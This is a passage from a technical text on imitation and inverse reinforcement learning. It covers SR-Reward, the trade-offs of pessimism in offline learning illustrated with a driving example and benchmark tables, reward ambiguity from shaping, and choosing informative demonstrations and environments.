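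*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards state-action pairs that lead to features the expert visits often. It lowers the reward near the demonstrations by adding noise to recorded steps and training the network to give the altered steps less reward the further they are from the originals. With the decay constant set to 1, the reward falls to 61% of the original at a distance of 0.5 and to 14% at a distance of 2.

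With an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, this reward beat BC on the harder robot-arm tasks, scoring 71 against 51 at stacking cubes and 52 against 20 at turning a tap. On simulated walking robots it did about as well as BC. Azad and colleagues warn that the noise covers only the area near the demonstrations, so rewards further away may still be too high. They therefore recommend the method for offline learning but not for a policy that explores. A reward for frequency also undervalues rare but important actions such as emergency braking, which matters more than most of what a good driver does often.

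### The price of pessimism

Penalising uncertainty can do harm when the best behaviour lies outside the demonstrations. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane and the car can't brake in time. Staying in the lane has an estimated return of −6. Swerving onto the hard shoulder has an estimated return of −2, but with a standard deviation of 3 because no demonstration shows it. If the method subtracts two standard deviations, the shoulder's value falls to −8 and the car stays in the lane, whereas subtracting one gives −5 and the car swerves.

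Demonstrations of ordinary driving can't show which of these settings is better, because both policies would drive identically in every recorded situation. A threshold controls CLARE's caution, and Yue and colleagues found that the best value varied between tasks, so they tuned it. On a benchmark, researchers can use the true return to tune such a setting. With a human expert, an engineer would need another way to judge it, such as watching the policy in difficult situations.

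Collecting more varied data reduces the penalty's drawback better than weakening the penalty does. If recordings of other drivers on the shoulder cut the standard deviation to 0.5, the first method values the shoulder at −3 and also swerves. The recordings don't have to show good driving, because they are used to teach the model what happens there. But they don't show how much the expert would dislike being on the shoulder, so the reward could still be wrong even if the model were perfect.

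A cautious reward can also cause problems later. If the road authority turns the hard shoulder into a normal lane, CLARE's reward may still be low there, and a new policy trained on that reward would then avoid the lane. If the caution is instead in a separate penalty or in the dynamics model, the engineer can replace that part when new data arrives, but would still need to check the reward on the shoulder.

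### Expert data when search is the bottleneck

GAIL and similar methods can fail when reinforcement learning takes too long to find the expert's behaviour. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree where the expert turns left at every fork. After 20 forks there are more than a million endpoints. If the current learned reward is positive at only two of them, a learner may have to search most of the tree to find either one, and may have to start again when the reward is next updated.

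Restarting the learner from states in the demonstrations would shorten the search. This is easy in a simulator but impossible on a real robot if the state is halfway through a backflip. A less demanding option is to add expert steps to the data from which the learner updates its policy. This sped up learning on four simulated robots, but the learner may still have to try the other branches to find that they are worthless.

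Wu and colleagues therefore use an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm for the policy updates. Such algorithms give low Q-values to actions missing from the data, so the learner has little reason to turn right. It still acts in the environment, and its own steps enter the data, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. The table shows how many training iterations the policy needed to reach 90% of the expert's return and stay there for five iterations. The first row uses expert data without pessimism, and the others use four offline algorithms.

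| Algorithm for the policy | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with expert data | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimism was faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but two of the algorithms were slower with it on Half-Cheetah, so the choice of algorithm matters. Each average comes from three or four runs. The experiments used about 64,000 expert steps per robot, far more than most of the imitation experiments described earlier, so pessimism might help less with a handful of demonstrations.

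Wu and colleagues also tested whether staying close to the expert makes a policy fragile. On Half-Cheetah, they replaced the policy's action with a random one 1% of the time. The best scores during training were 107% of the expert's return with CQL, 100% with SAC plus expert data, and 78% with BC. SAC did nearly as well as CQL, so the robustness probably comes from training in the environment rather than from pessimism. The random actions also occurred during training, so the test doesn't show how the policies would handle unfamiliar disturbances.

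In a maze that was hard to explore, the method with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for BC and 21% for SAC with expert data. CQL's pessimism clearly helped the search here. Wu and colleagues doubt that pessimism is the right approach if the learner can't reproduce the expert's policy, because the learner may then have to reach the same goal by a different path.

### Why pessimism can't resolve ambiguity

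Pessimism addresses missing data, but reward ambiguity remains even with complete data. In the world with states A and B, suppose the engineer has unlimited recordings of all four state-action pairs. The dynamics are then known exactly, so an uncertainty penalty is zero everywhere, but the flat and uneven rewards still explain the expert equally well.

The same holds with a penalty. In Zeng and colleagues' method, the policy depends on *r* + *U*, where *U* is the penalty. Adding a shaping bonus to *r* still leaves the action probabilities unchanged. *U* depends on the data and the model, not on *r*, so it can't be used to choose between rewards that differ only by such a bonus.

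An engineer could be pessimistic about the reward and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. This can work if the uneven and flat rewards are the only candidates. When "move" in B leads back to B, moving earns 9 more per step than staying under the uneven reward and the same under the flat one, so moving is the safer choice. But a third reward, with *V*(B) = −10 instead of 10, fits the expert just as well, and under it moving earns 9 less per step than staying. No choice in B is good under both uneven rewards, and more recordings in the original world won't help tell them apart.

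### Choosing demonstrations and environments

Active inverse reinforcement learning chooses the next demonstration by how much it is likely to reveal. Suppose two rewards are equally probable, and they predict that the expert will take some action with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The expected information from observing one choice is

$$I=H\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2}$$

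where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice in bits. One bit would settle the question completely.

Within one environment, the engineer can choose where a demonstration starts. Suppose the driver would steer left 60% of the time from 10 centimetres out under one candidate reward and 62% under the other. One observation there gives about 0.0003 bits of information about which reward is correct. If the figures are 55% and 95% from 80 centimetres out, an observation there gives 0.17 bits, more than 500 times as much. A demonstration from that position also shows how to recover, so it helps against drift too. The engineer must compute the candidate rewards, for which Bayesian IRL is a natural source, and accept the risk of putting the car in that position.

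Rewards that differ only by shaping predict the same behaviour from every state, so choosing where to start can't separate them, but changing the environment can. In the original two-state world, watching the expert choose in B gives 0 bits of information about the reward. In the altered world, the flat reward predicts moving 50% of the time and the uneven reward 99.99%, so watching the same choice gives 0.31 bits. If the expert moves seven times in a row, the uneven reward becomes about 128 times as probable as the flat one. A single "stay" makes the flat reward about 4,000 times as probable as the uneven one.

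A new environment may provide little information. If only the discount factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.89, an observation yields just 0.00045 bits. The engineer should therefore compute the predictions for several possible environments before asking the expert to act in any of them.

If the chosen environments identify the reward up to a constant, the result applies to dynamics that nobody has tested. Suppose that, apart from the constant, the learned reward is wrong by at most δ at every state-action pair. Then it misjudges the return of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), whatever the dynamics. The best policy for the learned reward can therefore lose at most

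$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy for the true reward. At δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is 10. The limit δ has to hold at every pair that either policy might reach, including the hard shoulder, and episodes must not end early, because the constant would then matter.

An engineer who cares about only a few new environments can stop collecting demonstrations sooner, once watching the expert in those environments would add no information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity is then harmless there.

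The main difficulty is arranging the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues note that demonstrations from two environments or with two discount factors are often unavailable, for example when someone is teaching a task to a single robot. The expert also needs time to adapt. A driver who expects slow steering will overshoot in a car with quicker steering, and an algorithm that assumes the driver's expectations are correct may conclude that the driver likes to swerve. Estimating the driver's beliefs along with the reward, as Wei and colleagues do, allows for such mistakes but adds a new ambiguity, because an action can look attractive either for its reward or for its expected outcome.

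### From symptom to first remedy

| What the engineer observes | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A cloned policy predicts held-out actions well but drifts, and the expert can still help | DAgger, or corrections in which the expert takes over |
| The same drift, with a simulator but no expert | GAIL or DRIL |
| The same drift, with neither | Stop or hand over control in unfamiliar states |
| The policy fails in situations that are rare in the recordings but common in use | Reweight the demonstrations |
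| A new policy earns more learned reward than the expert but behaves badly | Add varied data, then use a cautious offline method |
| Training in the environment rarely finds the expert's behaviour | Expert data and pessimistic Q-values in the policy updates |
| A cautious policy avoids useful behaviour that nobody demonstrated | Record what happens there before weakening the penalty |
| The reward works in the original environment but fails in well-covered states when the dynamics change | Demonstrations in a second environment, chosen so that the candidate rewards predict different actions |
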